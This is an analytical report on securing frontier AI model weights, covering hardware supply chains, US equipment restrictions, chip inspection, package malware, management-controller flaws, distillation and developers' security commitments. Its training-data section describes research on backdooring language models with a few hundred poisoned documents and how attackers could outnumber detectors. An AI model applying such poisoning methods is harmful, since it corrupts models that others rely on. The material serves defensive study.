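A second accelerator supplier has the opposite effect. A company that trains on Nvidia and Google chips puts weights on both, so an attacker needs to compromise only one supplier to steal them. If each supplier independently had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 9.75 percent. A second supplier still protects against shortages and lets the company move its work if it discovers a flaw in one kind of chip. But a company worried mainly about theft has a reason to keep its most sensitive model on one well-examined type of accelerator.

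#### The US restrictions of 2026

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that it considers a threat to national security. It generally refuses to authorise new models on the list, which keeps them off the US market. Badgi (2026) notes in *The FCC Covered List* that the list used to name particular companies but now also restricts whole categories of foreign-made technology.

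The Commission extended its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE equipment in June, according to *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026). On 22 July it voted to refuse authorisation to devices that contain certain components from listed Chinese firms. Its chair, Brendan Carr, said this would "fully close the component part loophole" (Ma (2026), *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms*, citing Reuters). A trusted brand's product can now be refused because of a Huawei part inside it.

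Optical transceivers were the hardest case for AI. These small modules at the ends of fibre-optic cables convert electrical signals to light and back, and a large cluster needs enormous numbers of them. In August the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese models to prevent data theft, malware and disruption (China Economic Review, *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices*, 2026). But Chinese firms shipped about two thirds of the world's transceivers in 2025 and took about 60 percent of the revenue from those for data communications. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts China's market share at 56 percent. American cloud companies would have borne much of the cost of a ban (Stanciuc, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, 2026).

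Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, reports that the final rule in September left transceivers out. Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, also report the exemption. The supply dependence runs in both directions because, according to Kwon, Chinese makers import some of the advanced components inside their transceivers.

A company can reduce this risk without a ban by having the accelerators encrypt their traffic before it reaches the transceiver. A malicious module could then interrupt the traffic but not read it.

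#### Power equipment

Inverters convert direct current from batteries and solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Their makers can often control them remotely, so a hostile state that controlled a maker might be able to switch off many at once. On 28 July the FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List (Miller (2026), in *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*). It narrowed the restriction within a month, according to Casper (2026), in *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*.

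President Trump followed on 26 August with an executive order on foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure* (2026) prohibits acquiring, importing, transferring or installing such equipment if the Secretary of Energy has determined that it poses an unacceptable risk. Nothing is barred until the Energy Department makes that determination, although headlines called the order a ban. The order covers 24 countries, including China, and equipment connected to lines of 69 kilovolts or more (Energy-Storage.news' *Trump cites 'unusual and extraordinary threat' in executive order* (2026)).

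The order covers grid-connected batteries and some of the backup power systems that data centres use, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. It excludes local distribution, so its effect on a cluster will depend partly on where the site connects to the grid. It also applies to equipment installed before the order (Morgan Lewis' *Bulk power system executive order* (2026)), which the department could tell operators to isolate, monitor or remove. The department has until 24 December 2026 to publish the rules, so a developer signing contracts before then can't be sure which transformers it will be allowed to keep.

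The Chinese embassy objected to the inverter plans as "overstretching of the concept of national security" (Ma (2026), in *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*). The objection is partly fair, because the US government has not published evidence of an implant in this equipment. But remote control is a normal feature of many inverters, and a buyer can reasonably worry about who has that control even if no attack has occurred.

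Dependence on Chinese parts is a danger even if none of them has been tampered with. Gladstone AI predicted that China would delay shipments of generators and transformers if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence (TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). A sudden ban on Chinese parts could also cause a shortage. IAPS recommends that governments first map which data-centre components come from China and then move those supply chains elsewhere. That order makes sense. Until other suppliers can meet demand, an operator would do better to stock spares than to refuse the only transformer it can get.

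### What inspection can find

Under the SL5 draft, the company would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that their security features work, for example that they reject unsigned firmware. It would also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The draft doesn't specify the sample size or how much tampering the inspections should be able to detect.

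#### How many chips to test

Suppose an attacker has altered K accelerators in a delivery of N, and the company tests n of them at random. If the test never misses, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 of 100,000 chips are altered, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one of them.

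| Altered chips among 100,000 | Chance that 1,000 tests find one | Tests for a 95% chance | The same, if the test misses half the altered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 | Not possible |
| 10 | 10% | 26,000 | 52,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 3,000 | 5,900 |

If the test destroys the chip, testing 26,000 accelerators would cost roughly $1.4 billion, which is prohibitive. A rack of 72 costs around $4 million, or about $55,000 per accelerator including its share of the rest of the rack.

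A company can do better by choosing which accelerators to test based on signs of possible tampering. The SP 800-53 catalogue suggests inspecting after signs such as changed packaging, a different factory or a different seller. If 5,000 of the accelerators had sat for a week in an unplanned warehouse, and all ten altered ones were among them, testing 1,000 of those 5,000 at random would find at least one about 89 percent of the time. The company needs good shipping records to target its tests this way, and those records would help more here than another X-ray machine.

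If the attacker instead altered the design, every chip contains the change, so a test that can detect it needs to be run on only one chip. A test that can't detect it would not help even if run on all 100,000.

#### What laboratories have detected

The best public trial of chip inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. One group made small changes to the design files of four chips, so that the files differed from the real chips in 40 places. The other group photographed the chips with an electron microscope and looked for the differences. It found 37 and missed three, all in the chip with the smallest features, which was made on a 28-nanometre process. It also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit elements.

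This is an impressive result for older chips, but the method is difficult to apply to an accelerator. The inspectors needed the original design files, which Nvidia does not give to customers, and they destroyed the chips to photograph them. A Blackwell accelerator also has 208 billion transistors, made with a much finer process.

X-rays might eventually avoid some of this. In 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. They used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building, on a sample a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. An X-ray machine that a data centre could buy will show an extra component on a board or a counterfeit package with the wrong contents, but not a changed transistor.

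Ordinary factory testing offers little more assurance. Guo and Tomlinson report that many chips with accidental defects now escape manufacturing tests, and a saboteur would design a flaw to pass those same tests.

Board-level inspection would be easier to improve, because nobody has good figures for it yet. An independent laboratory could alter some servers by adding components, replacing memory and modifying firmware, mix them with normal ones, and ask inspection companies to find them without saying how many there are. It would publish the share they found, the false alarms and the cost per server. Participants at a NIST workshop with the chip industry discussed using reference data sets to test and certify semiconductors, and a set of known bad boards would be a practical place to start. If inspectors missed most of the altered boards, the X-ray requirement in the SL5 draft would add little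 protection.

### Limiting what a bad part can do

An altered accelerator is of little use to a thief unless it can send data out. In a weight enclave, its traffic has to pass the bandwidth cap, and shielding weakens any radio signal. If a 1-terabyte model is spread evenly over 72 accelerators, each one holds only about 14 gigabytes of it. Splitting the model this way gives no protection if the altered chip can freely read its neighbours' memory, so the company should restrict which accelerators can read other accelerators' memory and which parts they can read.

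With this strategy, operators rely on the few devices that enforce the limits instead of on 100,000 accelerators. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies it extensively. The design splits a site that runs finished models into strictly separated parts. It connects them with data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the protocols between the parts. The critical components do as little as possible, so there is less to check.

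RAND says operators could build such a site today with proven technology, but recommends it only for uses such as national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The site has fixed software and limited connections. A research cluster that runs new code every day could use the diodes and the simple boundary devices but not the fixed software.

A company with 200 boundary devices could inspect every one. It could also buy spares from the same batches and have a laboratory take them apart. The SL5 draft's inspection techniques seem most worthwhile for boundary devices, which are also the 
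devices for which a company can most easily find a second supplier or commission its own design.

Limits on outgoing data don't stop sabotage, because a compromised accelerator can corrupt a training run without sending anything out. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Google handles accidental errors through software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. The same methods would catch some deliberate errors. If Google repeated a random 1 percent of its calculations on different accelerators, it would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a chip that falsified 300 results. A chip that falsified only one result would almost certainly go undetected, though a single wrong number rarely matters in a long training run. Repeating a calculation on a chip with the same design flaw would not reveal the error if both chips gave the same wrong answer.

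### Software packages

Attackers can tamper with software without intercepting a shipment. AI developers build on thousands of open-source packages, most of which they download from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for Python. An attacker can publish a package with a misleading name or take over the account that publishes a legitimate one.

| Package | What the malicious code did | Time before removal |
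|---|---|---|
| torchtriton (December 2022) | Copied login keys and files from machines that installed a test version of PyTorch | About five days |
| Two fake DeepSeek packages (January 2025) | Collected passwords and keys from the programs' settings | Under an hour |
| Fake Alibaba AI tools (May 2025) | Collected information about the user and machine, with the code hidden in a model file | Under a day |
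| LiteLLM (March 2026) | Collected cloud passwords, login keys and other secrets | Hours |

The two fake DeepSeek packages exploited the Chinese company's sudden fame, and the security firm Positive Technologies counted 222 downloads. ReversingLabs found the Alibaba imitations, which people had downloaded about 1,600 times. A malware scanner can miss code inside a model file, so developers should treat a downloaded model as a program.

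The LiteLLM case was the most serious of these because LiteLLM is a genuine and very popular package, which programs use to send requests to many AI models. The attackers had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically, and used it to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, said it was one of thousands of firms affected. People noticed the attack quickly, in part because a mistake in the malicious code crashed a user's computer.

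Short exposure times can therefore be misleading. Attackers who made fewer mistakes might have gone undetected for much longer. In the XZ case of 2024, someone spent more than two years earning the trust of a small project whose compression software is part of most Linux systems, then added a backdoor. The backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, until a Microsoft engineer investigated why his logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

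#### Waiting a week

A company could refuse any package version less than a week old. This would have kept out every malicious release in the table with little effort, but it would not have stopped the XZ backdoor. It would also delay security fixes, and Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack on it has shrunk sharply since 2018. The company would therefore need a fast way to approve urgent fixes, with a person reading exactly what changed.

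Waiting to install a new package works only if somebody else installs it first and notices the problem. Malicious code that activated only inside a particular company's network could be public for a week without doing anything suspicious. The SL5 draft's rules for weight enclaves reduce this risk, because a stolen cloud password is useless on a machine with no outside connection. The greater danger is to the ordinary office computers where engineers write and approve the code that later enters the enclave.

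### Training data

The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) treats data as a supply like any other. It concludes that existing practices, such as access controls and encryption, would reduce many of the risks but are poorly suited to others. Poisoning is the clearest example, since an encrypted dataset with strict access controls can still contain a document that someone wrote to corrupt the model.

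#### How few documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt a model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more data. Into each dataset they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. They trained several copies of each combination to check that the results weren't due to chance.

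The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

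Getting 250 documents into a dataset is not difficult. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could have taken control of 0.01 percent of the images in a large public dataset by spending $60 on expired domain names.

The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is a simple and harmless behaviour to teach, and teaching a model to secretly write insecure code might take far more examples. The largest model had perhaps a hundredth as many parameters as a frontier model. The main experiment also stopped before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might remove the behaviour. Earlier work by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) suggests it might not. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and three of their four attacks survived later training. The gibberish attack survived even when they poisoned only 0.001 percent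 of the data.

The result is good evidence against relying on dataset size for protection, but it does not show that 250 web pages could plant a useful backdoor in Claude or GPT-6.

#### Why screening is not enough

The SL5 draft requires all outside data to wait in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors check it for poisoned data and for inputs meant to mislead AI models. The detectors cover text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files, and apply stricter thresholds to riskier material such as training data. People then review what the detectors flag, or a sample of it if there is too much.

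Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They still require screening, and they ask companies to invest in research on better detectors. Even weak screening should stop some careless attackers.

Suppose a dataset of 15 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one clean document in a thousand. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 15 million clean ones. Discarding everything flagged would do the model little harm and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the number that worked in the experiment. But an attacker who knew the detector's success rate could plant 2,500 documents so that 250 got through, and a state could easily do ten times as much work.

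Buying data from known suppliers helps more when the supplier wrote the data than when the supplier collected it from the web. Even a supplier that writes its own data can be attacked, as Mercor was. A developer could save an exact copy of each public dataset when somebody first checks it, so that nobody can change the contents later.

Good records limit the harm when screening fails. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to track data from its arrival to its effect on the weights. The SL5 draft requires companies to record which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so that they can scan it again when detectors improve. If a later scan finds poison in the training data of a model already in use, the company can work out when the bad documents entered the training run and restart from a checkpoint saved before then. It would lose all the training done since that checkpoint, so it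 should store a few early ones for as long as it uses the model.

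## Where the five domains meet

The main objection to five separate security programmes is that an attacker can ignore the divisions between them. The attacker needs only one way in, and the easiest may be one that each team thinks another team is guarding.

This is a good reason to put one person in charge of anything that several teams share, such as the management controllers on the server boards, but a weaker reason to merge the teams, because protections in one domain can limit the damage when those in another fail. For example, a bandwidth cap still works after an intruder has taken over the machines behind it. The benefit is smaller when both protections can fail for the same reason, as they often can in a training cluster.

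### The management controller

A management controller has its own processor, network connection and passwords, and works even when the server is off. Administrators use it to restart the machine, see its screen or update it without walking to the rack. A hall with thousands of servers would be very hard to run without these controllers.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own attack team examined a widely used controller firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI). The team had no source code, but it found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits. It got from the controller into the host's operating system without any of the host's passwords. It also showed that it could turn off Secure Boot, which stops a server from starting with unsigned software. NVIDIA gave AMI the details so that it could fix the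 flaws.

An attacker who controls the host can steal the weights unless confidential computing protects them. Stopping a training run is even easier, since the controller can switch the server off.

One compromised controller can endanger the others because controllers usually share a network and run the same firmware. Researchers at the security firm Lava told Techzine that stolen login details often work on several controllers at the same site. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" and wants operators to protect them as strictly as anything they own.

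In *A Historic First*, Eclypsium, which sells firmware protection, describes a hypothetical attack that spreads from one controller to thousands of servers and makes them restart endlessly until someone intervenes by hand. This failure in machine security would quickly become a staffing problem. If each of 5,000 servers took ten minutes to repair, 20 technicians would need about 42 hours, and the SL5 draft would require escorts for any outside technicians among them.

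#### A flaw that attackers used

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that let a remote attacker bypass the login and take full control of a server. The attacker could then install malware, alter firmware or damage the hardware by changing its voltage. AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

AMI released fixes on 11 March, according to The Hacker News (2025). But operators get this firmware from their server manufacturers, and SecurityWeek notes that each manufacturer had to pass on the fix. HPE did so in March and Lenovo on 17 April, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*. An operator with Lenovo servers therefore waited 37 days, however diligent its machine team was. Its supply-chain team might have shortened the wait by putting a deadline for security fixes in the purchase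 contract.

On 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to fix the flaw or stop using the product.

CISA's alert does not identify the attackers or their victims, so it does not show that an AI cluster was attacked. But the affected products include HPE's Cray XD670, a server used for AI, and NetApp (2025) lists the same flaw in several of its storage products. One supplier's mistake could therefore have exposed both the machines that run a model and those that store it.

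#### Controllers on the open internet

Operators should never connect a management controller directly to the internet. In May 2026 Lava found 36,872 controllers that were reachable from the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). About two thirds gave out information that could help an attacker work out a password. Lava recovered the passwords of two controllers at a US company that rents out GPU servers, and the company fixed the problem after Lava reported it.

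Lava counted internet addresses at one moment and did not log in to the two machines whose passwords it had recovered, so BTW Media rightly warns against reading its figure as a count of break-ins. In August the security firm runZero reported about 86,000 exposed controllers and more than a dozen new flaws, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. These scans covered all kinds of organisations, so they are weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI or Anthropic manage their own controllers.

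An air gap would keep strangers on the internet away from the controllers but would not stop an employee or a technician who plugged a device into the management network. TechSpot reports that HD Moore, runZero's founder, recommends isolating each controller's connection instead of putting many controllers on a shared network. This would make it harder for an attacker to spread from one controller to the next.

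#### Five teams with a claim to it

The controllers concern all five teams, not just the machine and network teams. The supply-chain team would choose the server maker, and the personnel team would vet the administrators. The physical team is involved because some makers print the factory password on a label on the server.

InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) recommends giving baseboard management controllers a clear owner so that the infrastructure and security teams do not each leave them to the other. Outside companies make ownership harder to assign. According to BTW Media, the maker sets the defaults, an integrator connects the cables, the operator configures the firewall, and a customer may also get access.

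Suppose a fix for a serious controller flaw arrives three weeks before a training run ends. The machine team wants to install it immediately. The researchers don't want to interrupt thousands of servers, and the network team says the fix can wait because the management network is isolated. The network team may be right, but somebody has to check its claim and then decide. If the five teams have equal authority, the fix will probably wait because nobody can order it.

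### Domains that cover for one another

Some of the overlap between domains is deliberate. Thiergart and colleagues include several protections partly to make up for weaknesses in another domain.

| Weakness | What covers for it | If that fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting misses some spies (personnel) | Systems that require two people's approval (machine) | One recruit can copy the weights or keys alone |
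| An intruder may control the hosts (machine) | A cap on outgoing data (network) | A terabyte can leave in 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit link |
| Chips resist physical attack poorly (machine) | Guarded rooms (physical) | An attacker can attach equipment to a server |
| Locks do not stop people who are allowed in (physical) | Vetting and escorts (personnel) | A recruit can bring the equipment in |
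| An accelerator may contain a backdoor (supply chain) | The cap and radio shielding (network and physical) | The accelerator can send out any weights it can read |

Some of these dependencies form a circle. The company relies on approval software because it can't fully trust its staff, and on guarded rooms because it can't fully trust its hardware, but it relies on its staff to guard the rooms. A recruit who could enter those rooms unescorted and administer the approval software would undermine all three protections. The company can reduce this risk by never giving one person both powers.

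Thiergart and colleagues write that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". This is too pessimistic about their own design. Its cap runs on separate hardware, so it would still slow theft, though it would not prevent sabotage.

### The arithmetic of routes and layers

Suppose an attacker can choose among five routes, such as a software flaw or a bribed employee, and each defence holds with 95 percent probability. If the defences fail independently, the chance that all five hold is:

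0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The attacker therefore has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one way through. To have a 95 percent chance of holding all five defences, the company would have to make each one about 99 percent likely to hold.

Now suppose there is one route with two independent layers, and the attacker has to defeat both. If each fails 5 percent of the time, the chance that both fail is:

0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

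Critics of separate workstreams usually have the first calculation in mind, while defenders are thinking of the second. Both apply to a real cluster, which has several routes with several layers on each. The calculations also show why a company should fix its weakest route first. If the defenses on one route hold only 60 percent of the time, the overall figure cannot exceed 60 percent, even if the other four routes are perfect. If all five hold 95 percent of the time, the overall figure is 77 percent.

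#### When layers fail together

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, called the beta-factor model. If p is the chance that a layer fails and β is the share of its failures that also take out the other layer, then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 5 percent and β at 10 percent, both layers fail 0.70 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as independent layers would. A third layer with the same shared weakness lowers this only to 0.51 percent. More layers cannot bring it below 0.5 percent, because the shared cause alone makes them all fail that often.

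| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| Five routes, one layer on each | 23% |
| Five routes, two independent layers on each | 1.2% |
| Five routes, two layers on each, a tenth of failures shared | 3.5% |

The percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for β in an AI cluster, but shared causes are easy to find. Servers of different brands may run AMI's firmware, and one company may supply the accelerators, the network cards and the switches. An administrator who can update the controllers and also raise the bandwidth cap could defeat both the machine and network protections.

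Using different suppliers, as with the paired encryptors between sites, makes shared flaws less likely. But the SP 800-53 catalogue warns that diversity also adds complexity and can lead to mistakes. For example, a company with three brands of controller has three sets of fixes to track. Separating the administrators is usually cheaper. The people who can change the cap should have no accounts on the systems behind it, and vice versa.

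In the five-route calculation, if shared causes made the five defences always fail together, the chance that all of them held would rise from 77 to 95 percent. But any failure would then open every route at once.

### Copying a model through its answers

None of the five teams is clearly responsible for preventing distillation. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of it: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies claimed the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). The companies allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

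A bandwidth cap would hardly slow this down. A billion tokens would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in less than five hours. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by allowing no public access to the protected network. A company that sells access to the same model has to watch its customers instead. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' queries with the answers and using AI to screen prompts before the model responds.

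Much of the useful evidence may be in the billing department, whose staff can see that one buyer has paid for hundreds of subscriptions. They probably don't report to any of the five security teams. A company therefore needs someone responsible for the model's outputs who can combine payment records with query logs and suspend an account, even a profitable one.

#### China's reply

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

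The commerce ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. But this does not address the agencies' more specific complaint that the companies got unauthorised access through several disguised routes and broke the American companies' terms of use.

It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. But in April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The number of tokens isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show what else went into the models.

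An American developer could get a better estimate by training two copies of an open model, only one of them on a few billion tokens of answers from the developer's own best model, and comparing them on tasks the answers did not cover. If the copy trained on the answers did much better, the developer would have a strong reason to limit suspicious accounts more strictly, even if it lost some sales. If that copy did better only on tasks the answers covered, the developer should spend more of its budget on protecting weights and research secrets.

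### Ideas carried in conversation

People can leak research ideas in conversation, and written ideas are too short for a bandwidth cap to stop. A 300-token summary would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in about five milliseconds.

Thiergart and colleagues divide this problem between the physical team, which handles soundproof rooms, and the personnel team, which handles restrictions on custodians after they leave. They also ban cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones. A researcher in San Francisco therefore can't use the protected office for a video call about secret work with a colleague at another site. Some people will be tempted to make the call somewhere else, and if they do, the ban would have made a leak more likely.

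Neither team would necessarily notice, because the room would still meet the standard and the researcher would have signed the right agreements. The head of research is probably the best person to own this risk, because they know which ideas matter and who needs to discuss them. That person could pay for colleagues to travel, or organise projects so that people who share a secret work in the same building.

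### Putting someone in charge

The 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit bureau, shows what can happen when ownership is unclear. In March that year, its security staff emailed more than 400 people, telling whoever was responsible for vulnerable web software to fix it within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on the system that attackers entered in May. The attackers stayed for 76 days, and the breach affected about 148 million people.

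A 2018 report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had divided security and IT operations between separate teams without clear lines of authority. One group wrote the security rules and another had to carry them out. Equifax had other serious failings, including an expired certificate that stopped a monitoring device from inspecting traffic, so clearer lines of authority might not have prevented the breach.

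An AI company can keep its five teams and still name one owner for each important asset, including the weights, the checkpoints, the management network and the model's outputs. Each owner needs authority over work in other teams' areas. The management network's owner, for example, must be able to halt a training run for an urgent fix. The company also needs an up-to-date inventory, which BTW Media says should list each machine with its controller's address and its owner, so that old maintenance connections don't remain after the server or customer is gone.

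The SL5 draft includes physical security in the joint team that handles insider threats, but not the supply-chain team, which would manage the contract with an outside technician's employer. Adding the supply-chain team would be easy and would help in cases such as an outside technician plugging in an unauthorised device.

The teams also need to rehearse together. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends written response plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and sabotaged training data. If weights were being stolen, the network team might want to cut a connection at once, while the personnel team might want to leave it open long enough to identify the insider. The teams should settle that disagreement in an exercise before a real theft.

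#### Attack teams that can cross boundaries

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation with its permission. If the organisation hires one red team to test its network and another to test its doors, both could miss an attack that starts at a door and ends on the network.

In 2023 a CISA red team attacked a US federal civilian agency without warning its defenders and went undetected for about five months. CISA reported in 2024 that bureaucratic processes and decentralised teams had hindered the defenders. This is direct evidence that organisational divisions can help an attacker, but it comes from one agency, and CISA also found technical weaknesses such as poor logging.

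An AI company could measure the effect in its own cluster. Specialists would first test each domain separately, trying to get a marked dummy file the size of the company's model weights out of the protected network. A single team would then get the same goal, budget and time, but could combine bribery, borrowed badges, planted devices and software attacks. Volunteers would play the recruits. The company would record how long it took for any defending team to raise an alarm, and for someone to connect alarms from different teams.

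If the combined team got the file out after every separate test had failed, the gaps would be between the domains, and the company should strengthen its asset owners before buying more equipment for any one team. If the combined and separate tests succeeded at the same weak point, the domain containing it would need more work.

Such tests need permission from everyone whose property they involve. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies arrested two security testers inside a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building, and nobody had told the sheriff. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later. A developer that rents its data hall could easily make the same mistake, so it should get written permission from the landlord and agree on how the guards can confirm that an intruder is part of the exercise.

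## Whether companies can finish all five, and what needs government

An AI company can on its own limit outgoing data, separate its administrators' powers and require two people to approve access to the weights. It cannot redesign the accelerators it buys from Nvidia, check job applicants against intelligence files, or hire attackers with the NSA's tools to test its defences. Working alone, it could make good progress in all five domains but probably could not bring machine or personnel security up to the SL5 standard.

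The Task Force proposes starting the slowest work now and keeping the option of SL5 open. Nevo wants the US government to lead a national programme. Sceptics doubt that any amount of work would keep a determined state out for long, and would rather limit the harm a stolen model can do.

### What a company has to start first

The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 in six months. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

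AI servers now arrive in 8 to 16 weeks through some channels, which is less than six months, but the electrical equipment for a new site takes much longer, according to Jhaveri in *The AI data center bill of materials*. Hardly anyone has published figures for the other slow steps.

| Domain | Slowest step | Lead time | Whom the company depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Getting security features into a new accelerator | Years; no published figure | Chip makers |
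| Network | Moving research onto an isolated network | Six months for a small prototype at Anthropic; no figure for a full network | Mostly itself |
| Physical | Power equipment for a new site | 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, 80 to 210 for large transformers | Manufacturers, utilities and specialist builders |
| Personnel | Setting up a serious vetting programme | No published figure | Investigators and lawyers, and perhaps Congress |
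| Supply chain | Replacing a supplier of critical parts | No published figure | A few manufacturers |

A large transformer ordered in early December 2026 would arrive between June 2028 and December 2030. An order that took more than about 160 weeks would miss even the later target year. A developer whose site already has enough power avoids this wait but may have to rebuild an existing hall at extra cost.

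The accelerator is harder to work around. If, for illustration, chip makers need two years to design a new security feature and another year to get from tapeout to large deliveries, a feature that Nvidia agreed to today would reach customers at the end of 2029. The chip therefore probably determines when a company with a suitable site can finish. The company could finish sooner if its own engineers managed to verify all the code that touches the weights, or if it accepted a less secure chip and relied more on guards.

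Vetting could take even longer if it needs a new law, because no one can predict when Congress will pass one. Classified contracts and information-sharing agreements, two other routes that Thiergart and colleagues name, might be quicker.

Because of these lead times, a company that chose the six-month option would need the hardened building, the right chips and the vetted staff before it decided to switch. Waiting to switch would save little of the construction cost and would mainly postpone the disruption to its research.

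The essay *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests a less optimistic timeline, in which SL5 could take five years of research and development. If that work began when the Task Force was founded in March 2025, it would end in 2030.

### What developers have promised

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detail. In 2024 Anthropic described its planned controls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's standard for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The plans were not binding, but they touched all five domains:

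- Only approved software would run on employees' devices.
- Fake model weights on the network would act as bait for intruders.
- Specialists would sweep the company's premises for listening devices.
- Employees would get temporary access to the weights only after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval.
- Automatic scanners would check outside software packages before anyone could download them.

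Most of this protects offices, software and cloud accounts. The hardware item, for example, covers employees' computers but not accelerators. That made some sense when Anthropic rented its computing. In October 2026, as it began building more of its own data centres, it added physical data-centre security and platform security to its public goals.

Its main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key improvements by 1 July 2027. It also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff, intruders or other AI systems.

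Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists two harder projects that did not make the company's first selection: a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles and a study of using confidential computing throughout model development. The company instead chose a small isolated research environment and a way to prove which model produced a given output. The second of these helps against sabotage because outputs from a secretly swapped or altered model would fail the check.

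ASL-3 has never covered the strongest attackers. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured it by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers" (Anthropic). In May 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, that definition could include some administrators at the cloud companies Anthropic rents from.

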